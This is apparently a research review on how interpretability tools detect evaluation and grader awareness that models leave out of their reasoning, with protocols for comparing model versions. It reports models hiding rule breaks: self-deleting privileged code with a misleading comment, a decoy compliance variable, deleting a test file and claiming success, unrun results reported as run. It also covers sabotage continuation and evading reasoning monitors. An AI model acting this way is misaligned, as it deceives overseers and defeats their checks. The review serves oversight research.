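The labels in such tests may also be wrong. A model organism that states a falsehood is lying only if it believes the opposite. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing organisms often lack this belief, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. If a model sincerely repeats a falsehood from its training, a lie detector is right not to flag it, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could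 verify in the chain of thought.

### Standing traits and single responses

The audit differs from the marker test partly in that an auditor can combine evidence from many prompts. Suppose a tool reports a suspicious theme in 30% of responses from a model with a hidden objective and in 20% of responses from a normal one. A single report is poor evidence, and the tool's AUC for classifying single responses is only 0.55. Over 200 responses from each model, however, the expected counts are 60 and 40. If the errors are independent, the model with the hidden objective will have the higher count about 99% of the time.

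Combining responses does not remove errors that every response shares. If a tool's output mentions reward models whenever the tool is applied to a chatbot's activations, more readings will repeat the mistake. Auditors therefore need a similar model without the trait for comparison, and developers do not always have one.

An auditor can also follow up leads. If an NLA produces many false descriptions and one true one, the auditor can discard the false ones by questioning the model. *AuditBench* counts one correct guess out of ten as success. In the marker test, by contrast, a tool has to rank each response correctly from activations at one point, and being right about the model in general doesn't count.

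A hidden objective may also be easier to read than a model's recognition that it is being tested. Training instills the objective, which can then be active whatever the prompt. In a model with the same kind of objective, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in Jacobian lens readings regardless of the prompt. Recognition of a test depends on the prompt and may be present at only a few tokens.

Success at finding standing traits therefore doesn't show that the tools can tell whether a particular chain of thought is honest. Calculating a disclosure rate requires knowing at least how often the state was present, and the marker test measures how well the tools could determine that.

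### Do trained models hide things the way natural ones do?

A serious objection to all these tests is that a planted secret may look different inside a model from one that arises in ordinary training, and may be easier to find. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which introduced the secret-word model, reported that interpretability tools could reliably extract the word. In the first draft of their later benchmark, Cywiński and colleagues found such tools unrealistically effective on this kind of model, because the small training set had biased the model's activations towards the secret. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

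Planted behaviour may also be harder to find, or may not involve the state that a tool is meant to detect. Qwen could have learned to use the sign on multiple-choice questions out of habit, without any belief about being tested. It still used the sign on 98.3% of MMLU questions when the system prompt said it was deployed for a business customer. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so this result does not rule out a belief about being tested. But if the sign were partly a habit, a tool that correctly detected beliefs about evaluation would score badly. Smith and colleagues argue more generally that after fine-tuning a model to behave deceptively, researchers still face much the same problem of establishing what it believes and wants.

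A probe trained on the sign itself could show whether the activations contained the information, which would help to distinguish a failure of the tools from a failure of the label. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately did not train their tools on the sign, because someone evaluating a real model would have no such label.

The researchers respond to the worry that the test was unfair by arguing that it was easy in several respects. The model relied on conspicuous cues, such as answer options and formatting instructions, and showed that it had recognised them with a sign shortly afterwards. A natural model might rely on subtler cues and give no outward sign. This is a good argument that the cues were easy to recognise, but not that the resulting state was easy to read. The tools came from the original Qwen, and four stages of training may have changed how the model represents evaluation.

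The poor scores therefore do not establish that the tools would fail on a natural model. But they do mean that anyone who relies on a tool's count of unspoken suspicions needs other evidence that the tool works, and the successful audit does not provide it. The marker test also hardly covers the situation that first raised the question. AISI found the gap between what Opus 4.6 recognised and what it mentioned while the model was working as a simulated research assistant, but Donnelly and colleagues' model almost never used the marker in simulated workplaces, even when the system prompt described the task as an evaluation.

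## What have laboratories found inside their own models?

Developers can read the activations of any model they train, but outsiders cannot do this with commercial models, which is partly why they build model organisms. Anthropic publishes some of its findings in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Nobody knows whether the reasoning in these cases was honest or concealed, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how the researchers chose their transcripts and whether a careful reader could have reached the same conclusion from the text alone.

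In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The researchers used SAE features and an activation verbaliser, the half of an NLA that turns activations into text, to examine two of the company's own coding sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and covered it up. They have not seen this behaviour in the final version.

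In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code that would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have into a configuration file, and made the code disable itself afterwards. In a comment, the model gave the innocent explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the cleanup, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection".

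In the other session, the model had to estimate a number without reading certain database records. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the leak was accidental, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

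A monitor reading the text could have caught both, because the model called its workaround "sneaky" and wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations were mainly useful for judging motive. They cast doubt on the comment about file comparisons and supported the view that the broad search was accidental.

An active "concealment" feature is weak evidence that a model intends to conceal something, though. In another session, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model left an opening for the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser, however, described the model as judging that "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing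 so was wrong.

### Tests that Mythos Preview did not mention

Case studies cannot show how often a model leaves something out, so Anthropic used its automated audits, in which one model puts another through simulated scenarios. The researchers removed transcripts whose set-up mentioned evaluation. They ran the verbaliser on the token just before each of the tested model's turns, and a grader looked for evaluation awareness in both the verbaliser's descriptions and the text. The grader found no sign of it in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and some form of awareness in 7.6%. The disclosure rate, meaning the share of that last group in which the model mentioned a test, was below one half.

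As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of real coding work and found unmentioned awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The verbaliser evidently does not describe everything as a test. But the audits involve situations such as buying uranium or facing shutdown, which rarely arise in real coding work. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, where the false positive rate matters most and is unknown.

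The measured rate also depends on whether turns, conversations or investigations are counted. In 28.7% of conversations, the model showed awareness of evaluation that it did not mention. A majority of investigations, which each contain several conversations, showed some awareness, perhaps partly because some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

Anthropic also built a probe from contrasting prompts, but it was noisy and its results agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Both tools flagged all four examples in the card. In one, a customer of a fictional credit union hints at suicide while adding a beneficiary to an account. The model gently offers crisis lines and reasons about the customer as a person in distress, while the verbaliser's output includes "This is an AI safety test scenario". Leaving out this suspicion is not necessarily dishonest, because a model that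 suspects a test still has good reason to treat the person as real.

### Writing for a grader

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to work without macros, Python or scripts. It wrote a script that used macros anyway, and set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True at the top. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbaliser described the variable as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

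Anyone reading the script could see that the variable was false, and most would guess why it was there. The verbaliser gives the same explanation, but it is also a language model and could have generated it from activations that encoded only the script. Anthropic did not test whether a representation of a grader caused the behaviour. One way would be to suppress that representation and see whether the model still adds the variable.

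In a second task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that file, arguing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens. SAE features indicated awareness of breaking a rule, but none referred to grading. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because grading came up so often, and suspects that the SAE was too limited to represent it. Recurrence is only modest support for a claim about a model's motives. The system prompt also said the model would earn a reward for passing the tests, so some representation of grading is unsurprising.

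In June, Anthropic went from describing such episodes to measuring rates in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The researchers sorted coding environments from training by the risk that a model would exploit the grader. They applied an NLA to 50 random tokens per transcript and judged whether its descriptions showed awareness of a grader. A Claude model then reviewed the results in context. It labelled the awareness "nominal" if the model being studied only assumed a grader existed, and "exploitative" if that model was considering how to satisfy one.

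Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. The model hardly ever wrote down either kind. Digital Applied (2026) reports hidden awareness in about 24% of episodes in high-risk environments and exploitative awareness in about 6%. The text of Anthropic's card supports the pattern but gives neither percentage, so both are best treated as approximate. Both percentages are also for a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic warns that the two versions could behave quite differently.

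The reviewing model had a summary of each training environment, which may have made it more likely to find grader awareness where graders mattered most. The probes help guard against this bias. The researchers built them by contrasting prompts about writing code with prompts about writing code for a grade. Probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher on the transcripts that the NLA method had flagged.

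During training, hidden awareness became more common in the high-risk environments. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also raised more alerts, though it flagged far fewer episodes. Someone reading only that text would have seen that hidden awareness was rising but underestimated how common it was. The monitor also looked only for references to guidelines or instructions that the task did not contain, which is a narrower category than hidden awareness.

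The researchers then tested whether the hidden state affected the model's behaviour. When they steered against grader awareness, the model's messages less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The model's reward also fell, but its solutions changed little. This is stronger evidence than the macro case, because an unmentioned state measurably affected what the model told users.

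Grader awareness is not the only cause of these habits. Making the training prompts look more like real use also reduced them, but had only a modest effect on awareness. The researchers did not steer the model towards grader awareness to see whether it would cheat more, an experiment Anthropic suggests.

### Denser reasoning and measures that disagree

Anthropic's June card also confirms that Mythos 5's reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, usually because of jargon and clipped phrases. The worst cases came from a card puzzle, where the reasoning in most long episodes became incomprehensible towards the end of training. Even so, in SHADE-Arena, a test where a model attempts a harmful side task while being monitored, Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

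Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness on the same audits. The first was the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA descriptions referred to a test, and the second was a combined score from three probes. For the third, the researchers asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation was artificial. All three measures separated audits from real use and rose as scenarios became more suspicious, but they were only weakly correlated with each other.

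The measures differed most clearly on audits built from real coding sessions. The probes scored these about the same as actual sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question both indicated much more awareness. A developer relying on the probes might conclude that realistic scenarios had solved the problem of evaluation awareness. Anthropic suggests that either evaluation awareness has several forms or some of the measures are poor. Until someone settles which explanation is right, none of the measures can serve as s, the share of interactions in which the state is present.

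The researchers also changed their method between releases. They read one token before each turn for Mythos Preview, but sampled 300 tokens from the model's own turns for Mythos 5. Comparing the results therefore cannot show whether hidden awareness rose or fell.

### Fewer remarks from Opus 5

In July, Anthropic reported that, in its audits, Claude Opus 5 mentioned possible tests less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic called the reason "unclear". The same question arose with Opus 4.6.

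The activation evidence in the Opus 5 card does not show whether unmentioned thoughts about grading became rarer. An automated investigator used an NLA on transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic lists recurring themes, including hidden graders, fabricated facts and user approval that nobody had given, but does not report how often they occurred. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", and the final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Unmentioned thoughts about grading may therefore have persisted, but testing for a decline would require the same measurement on representative samples from both Opus 5 and an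 earlier model.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 as a simulated research assistant, much as it had tested Opus 4.6. In one test, the model had to continue a transcript in which it was already sabotaging safety research.

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the synthetic copy out of a pair | 72% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| Actively continues the sabotage | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 13.6% | 0.1% |
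| Reasoning and output disagree | 2.7% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 1.6% |

Sabotage is measured by actions, so a change in what the model writes about itself cannot explain the fall. Opus 5 behaved better in this test. But it was also the best at recognising AISI's imitations of real use, and it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of ordinary runs and 2.8% of continuations. AISI credits these low rates mainly to its more realistic environments, which is hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy on pairs unless the model distinguishes the two only when asked. The last row compares the reasoning with the output, so it would miss a consideration that appeared in neither.

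### More talk of graders in Mythos 5.1

The September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two sets of safeguards. This time Anthropic measured how often the model wrote about graders during training, excluding prompts that described the grading. The model did so in most of the longer coding episodes from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little after that. On matched tasks from 16 environments, Opus 5 did so about as often. In environments that train alignment and good conduct, the rate was about 5% by the end of training.

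These rates seem to reverse the finding for Mythos 5, which rarely stated its awareness of graders. If the new model discloses more, monitors have more evidence to use. But the earlier text monitor searched only for references to instructions that did not exist, while the new one counted any reasoning about a grader. That difference could account for much of the change.

Anthropic's NLA investigator again found considerations that the text left out. In one session, an early snapshot of the model, which had no way to run code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's descriptions included the observation that the model "never actually ran it in the session". A reader could tell from the transcript that the model's claim was false, but the activations add some evidence that the model registered this as it wrote, which would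 make the claim a lie rather than an honest mistake.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning text better than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, and calls this weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. In a test on real Linux machines, the model completed a harmful side task undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it. The researchers had optimised its instructions for stealth, so these figures measure ability, not inclination. The results also show that a model can complete some covert tasks while writing very little, which leaves a text monitor with little to check.

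OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, better evasion of monitors that read the model's reasoning. The signs of awareness could have increased because the model recognises tests more often or because it says so more often. The evasion results, like those of Anthropic's stealth tests, measure what the model is able to do. Neither result shows how often the model recognises a test without saying so. Measuring that would require activation readings from the same runs.

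### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its safety results overstate how safe it is. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect by steering models to be less aware that they are being evaluated, then repeating its audits.

Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview using three directions derived from contrasting prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Steering against these directions reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially helping users with misuse. Deception rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still behaved better on average than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

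The results for Mythos 5 were weaker. Anthropic steered the model at a tenth of the earlier strength, on 200 scenarios chosen partly because they often led models to mention tests. Only one direction, for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced these mentions and increased misaligned behaviour. Some arbitrary directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount. Part of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

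The directions may also change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that the direction contrasting a test with a conversation may make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic saw the same in some of its experiments. A friendlier model might comply with harmful requests more often, regardless of its awareness of being tested.

In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often identified a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway, or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness contributes more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. If so, a model that raises the right concerns in a test may not act on them in real use.

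Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. Removing words for artificiality from Sonnet 4.5's activations led to some blackmail, and the studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite disagree about whether written remarks change behaviour. Mythos Preview's alignment scores were not obviously different in scenarios with a lot of unmentioned awareness, although those scenarios also differed in subject. Suspicion can also accompany bad conduct. The patterns Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include cases where the model internally treats the environment as fake, sees an opening for an unauthorised action and takes it.

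Claude models are probably somewhat less willing to go along with dubious requests when they recognise a test. In the steering experiments, researchers found no model that schemed whenever it believed it was unobserved. But they kept the steering weak to avoid damaging the output, and it reduced mentions of testing without eliminating them. Fully removing the models' recognition of tests could therefore have a larger effect than these experiments showed.

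### What outsiders cannot check

Someone who can use a released model but can't see its activations can rerun prompts and count what it writes. They cannot apply the NLA to different tokens or find out how many innocent transcripts produce equally suspicious descriptions. That number matters a great deal because Anthropic's investigator looked mainly at transcripts that another monitor had already flagged, and had been told to look for a mismatch between the activations and the text.

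Many of the findings also concern unreleased models. The cover-ups came from early versions of Mythos Preview, the grader study used a different version of Mythos 5, and most of the NLA work on Opus 5 used an early snapshot. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat even the behavioural parts of these experiments on the same models.

AISI had access to a pre-release version of Opus 5 and its full chain of thought. In a statement Anthropic reproduces, AISI says it cannot be confident that good results represent behaviour in real use, because models may recognise that they are being evaluated and act on it without saying so.

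Anthropic has another Claude model, with access to many of its internal discussions, review the cards. The review of the Opus 5 card led to revisions. The review of the September card found it accurate but included reservations about which incidents it described. Such a review can catch a card that misreports what the staff believe, but it does not test whether the NLA's output was correct, and the reviewer is one of the company's own products. Anthropic acknowledges that external testers, not its internal evaluations, caught recent incidents such as a model reading files outside its sandbox.

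Public NLAs for open-weight models let researchers test the method, as Dingeto and Denamganaï did. These tests cannot settle claims about Claude's activations, because error rates vary by model and by kind of content. An outside evaluator could check such claims if given access to the activations and to a random sample of transcripts, including some that no monitor had flagged.

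## How can a model be compared before and after training?

Running the same interpretability tool on a model before and after training can show what training changed only if researchers know the tool's accuracy on both versions. Training may have altered how often the model suspects it is being tested, how often it writes that suspicion down, and how well the tool detects the suspicion. If the tool has become less sensitive, it can detect less suspicion even when the model is as suspicious as before.

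A model's written reasoning can change a lot over a short stretch of training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that stated evaluation awareness roughly doubled between two versions of an open reasoning model. The later version differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is unusually clean. But it measures only how often the model mentions being tested (m = s × d), so the later version may have recognised more tests (s), disclosed more of what it recognised (d), or both. OpenAI recommends studying "metagaming" (its term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario) throughout training, because models may stop writing it out legibly.

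### Correcting for the detector's errors

The earlier correction for a probe's errors works for any detector. Written with specificity, the share of true negatives that the detector leaves unflagged, instead of the false positive rate, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 80% flags 30% of the old version's responses and 12% of the new version's. If training didn't change the detector's specificity or sensitivity, the true rate fell from 0.25/0.75 = 33% to 0.07/0.75 = 9%. But if training lowered the sensitivity to 26%, the new rate is 0.07/0.21 = 33%, the same as before. The table also includes a mention rate that falls from 10% to 3%.

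| | Before training | After, same sensitivity | After, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| True rate (s) | 33% | 9% | 33% |
| Mentioned in the text (m) | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Disclosure rate (d) | 30% | 32% | 9% |

The last two columns have the same flags and text. If the sensitivity held, the model suspects tests less often than before and discloses about the same share of its suspicions. If the sensitivity fell, the model suspects tests just as often as before but discloses less than a third as much.

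Errors in specificity matter most when the state is rare. If the detector flags ten of 200 innocent responses from the new version, its false positive rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate could then be between about 4% and 12%.

### How detectors go stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often routine updates damage a probe. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in up to twelve ways. A probe counted as damaged if its AUC fell by at least 0.05. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, damaged about 2% of the probes. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights damaged between 43% and 54%, depending on the method. The table gives the results for all updates together.

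| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in sensitivity at 1% false positives | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

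After training, a probe's AUC can fall only slightly while its sensitivity falls a lot. For the probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median loss of AUC was only 0.014, but at a strict threshold they missed another 11.7% of the high-stakes cases. Training on a behaviour sometimes, but not always, damages the probe that detects it. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes, while fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable.

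Some probes have kept working after heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from another model's outputs. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by no more than 0.027. Tsatsos used XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

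A probe's flag rate can change even when its AUC is stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on benign prompts that sound harmful. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. The prompts were the same, so the probes had become less specific to harmful requests. The reasoning models may also represent more of these prompts as harmful, which the flag rate can't distinguish from probe error.

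When a stale probe fails, the information is usually still in the activations but encoded differently. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Dingeto found the same in much smaller models, where probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps although the information remained fully recoverable. Reinforcement learning may sometimes affect probes less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that it had barely changed the activations of several open models. But *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports drift during reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot assume that a probe will still work afterward.

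### Keeping the old detector or fitting a new one

Researchers can fit a detector to the old version and apply it unchanged to both versions. If checks on known cases show that its sensitivity and specificity have held, a change in the corrected rate reflects a change in the state it detects. If its accuracy has fallen, researchers can sometimes repair it without new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in a set of 216, though by a lenient standard that required a probe only to recover half its lost AUC or exceed an AUC of 0.70.

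This repair can mislead a comparison of the two versions because the map learns to predict the old activations. If the old version represented every multiple-choice question as a test, the map may learn to add that representation back for every such question. The repaired probe would then detect a representation that the new version no longer has. Fitting the map on prompts unrelated to tests should reduce this risk.

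Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They describe each prompt x by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference prompts, a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>k</sub>:

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a<sub>1</sub>)), …, angle(g(x), g(a<sub>k</sub>))]

Here g joins the activations from all layers into one long list. If training rotates all these lists together, the angles between them stay the same, so a probe trained on the angles should still work. Such probes held up better than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models. Very simple probes may also transfer well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports in its abstract that "mean-shift" probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred best between models.

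Even the angle-based probes can fail on a new model. A probe that predicted whether a mathematics solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79. Researchers who used only the transferred probe might have concluded that GPT-OSS does not represent whether its solution will be correct. Refitting the probe on the new version of a model guards against this mistake.

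Heidari and colleagues refitted their evaluation-awareness probe at each stage of Olmo3's training, using the same 16 pairs of prompts. The probe's direction changed during supervised fine-tuning. Its cosine similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, where 1 means identical. The directions at the three later stages were almost the same, with similarities of at least 0.998. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning would therefore probably have kept working without being refitted, but one fitted to the base model might not have.

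In the last stage of the larger model's training, mentions of evaluation rose from 3.8% to 6.1%, although the activation direction for "evaluation" barely changed. Steering the activations towards "evaluation" also raised the score for such mentions more than it had one stage earlier. This fits a rise in disclosure better than a rise in recognition, but the direction could stay the same even if the model recognised tests more often.

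A refitted probe is a new detector with its own threshold and errors, so researchers cannot compare its flag rate directly with the old one's. Its labels also record which prompts were tests, which may differ from the ones the model recognised as tests. Both designs assume that the developer has not trained the model against the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies such training with frozen, continuously updated and retrained probes.

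### Describing the difference in words

Researchers can also work directly with the difference between the two versions' activations on the same prompt:

Δ(x) = h<sub>new</sub>(x) − h<sub>old</sub>(x)

Subtracting a model's activations before training from its activations after training removes whatever both versions represent in the same way. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the difference often contains information about what the model was fine-tuned for, even on the first few tokens of random text. The paper's method, the activation difference lens, converts this information into words and can also add the difference back to the model to exaggerate the change.

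In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such differences to public NLAs for four open models. These NLAs had learned to describe single activations, so the researchers first tested them on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman". At the best token position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word ("queen" in this example), and they almost never contained the subtracted word.

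They then compared each original model with 20 versions that had learned to hide a secret word. The descriptions named the word for most of these versions. The signal was often strongest at tokens before the user's message, where the activations do not depend on what the user asks, so an auditor could find the secret without having the model write anything. The words "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up for nearly every version, so finding either is little evidence that it is the secret word.

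Further training on activation differences made the verbalisers better at identifying secrets not included in that training. The share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, apparently because the reward was for naming the word. An auditor who cares about concealment would need descriptions that include both the word and the fact that the model is hiding it.

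The NLAs did less well with broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three models whose training on harmful advice had made them broadly misaligned. An agent used each tool's output to work out what the training had done, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 with the activation difference lens, 3.2 with an activation oracle, 2.7 with an NLA, and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with the genre of a text, and the agent often mistook this for the main finding. The original NLA also became unusable on a version of Qwen after it had trained on trillions more tokens, mostly of code.

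Subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, which is its main limitation for measuring disclosure. If both versions recognise a test in the same way, that recognition cancels out, so a difference with no sign of suspicion doesn't rule out a suspicion they share. Differences are good for finding changes nobody thought to look for, but they cannot be used to determine s.

### What post-training adds to the workspace

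*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model, using the Jacobian lens to list the words each was ready to output. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Partway through that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model.

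A comparison like this could mislead if the lens worked less well on the base model. However, on nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, the lens detected words such as "sorry" and "grief" in both models while they were responding. While the models were still reading the user's message, it detected these words strongly in the post-trained model but more weakly in the base model. Since the lens could detect them in the base model later, the weaker result during reading was probably a real difference between the models.

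Post-training can also add content that never appears in the text. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. Right after that, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readings and much less in the base model's. The post-trained model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. This is not evidence of deception, because the researchers had forced the choice, but someone reading only the text would have missed the apparent conflict.

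### A case where conduct and activations changed together

The same researchers also tried to improve a model's conduct by changing what it was ready to say. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, works like this:

1. Start Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten thousand tasks and stop each one partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in front of it.
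4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and question alone.

The training never shows the model how to behave in the task itself. But if the model reasons with representations of things it might say, learning to reflect when asked should also affect how it behaves when it isn't asked to reflect.

The researchers tested this in two settings. In one, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more work. A grader scored each response from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). After training, the lens showed more words such as "honestly", "truth" and "ethical". The researchers ablated the directions for many of these words to see whether the improvement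 in honesty depended on them.

| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training | Before, words ablated | After, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, ablating the new concepts reversed about five-sixths of the gain and left the original model unchanged. This is good evidence that those concepts produced most of the improvement. On the deceptive roles, the ablation reversed about half of the gain, but it also made the original model more dishonest, so part of the reversal may not come from removing anything the training added.

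Ethical words are unsurprising after training on essays about ethics, so the ablation is the more important evidence. But removing the directions for "honestly" and "truth" could make an admission harder to phrase without weakening the model's disposition to admit things. Ablating the directions for equally active but unrelated words in the trained model would help rule this out.

This is a useful positive case because the researchers measured the model's behavior as well as its internal content. After training, the model more often admitted outright that the agent had invented the bug, and more often refused the hidden aim and told the user about it. Checking the activations alone would have shown only that the model had become more disposed to use ethical words.

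### A protocol for comparing two versions

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods and failures described so far, not an established standard.

1. **Match the conditions.** Give both versions the same prompts, system prompts and sampling settings, and include ordinary use as well as tests. Where possible, compare versions that differ by a single stage of training.
2. **Score behaviour and text separately.** One judge assesses only actions and final answers, and another counts mentions in the reasoning. Neither knows which version produced a response.
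3. **Read the activations on two kinds of text.** Each version's own responses show what it represented while writing. A fixed set of transcripts, fed to both versions, removes differences that come only from the wording.
4. **Use several independent tools.** These could include a frozen probe, a refitted one, a Jacobian lens calculated separately for each version, and an NLA. Choose the layers, tokens and thresholds in advance and keep them the same where the tool allows it.
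5. **Measure the errors again.** Plant known cases in both versions, for example by giving each the extra training that Donnelly and colleagues used to make a model mark the tests it recognised. Then correct the flag rates and calculate s and d, with margins of error.
6. **Test what the state does.** Ablate or steer it in both versions, use random directions as controls, and measure the effect on conduct and on mentions.

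The table shows the results to expect under three explanations, using evaluation awareness as the example.

| Measurement | Fewer tests recognised | More openness | More concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the text (m) | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Corrected internal rate (s) | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Disclosure rate (d) | Steady | Rises | Falls |
| Conduct when nothing is mentioned | Depends less on whether a task looks like a test | No clear prediction | Still depends on whether a task looks like a test |
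| Effect of removing the state | Small, because it is now rare | Fewer admissions | Conduct changes although the text gave no reason |

The model may also both recognise fewer tests and disclose a smaller share of those it does recognise. For other states, such as an intention to cheat, a fall in s suggests that the model behaves better, but does not show that it has become more honest about the cheating that remains.

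Montoya and colleagues' coding models come close to the concealment pattern, but resampling rather than training removed the mentions of testing from their reasoning. The cheating model in the Jacobian lens study is closer to a case of incomplete repair. After safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in longer coding tasks, and its lens readings still showed some of the suspicious words.

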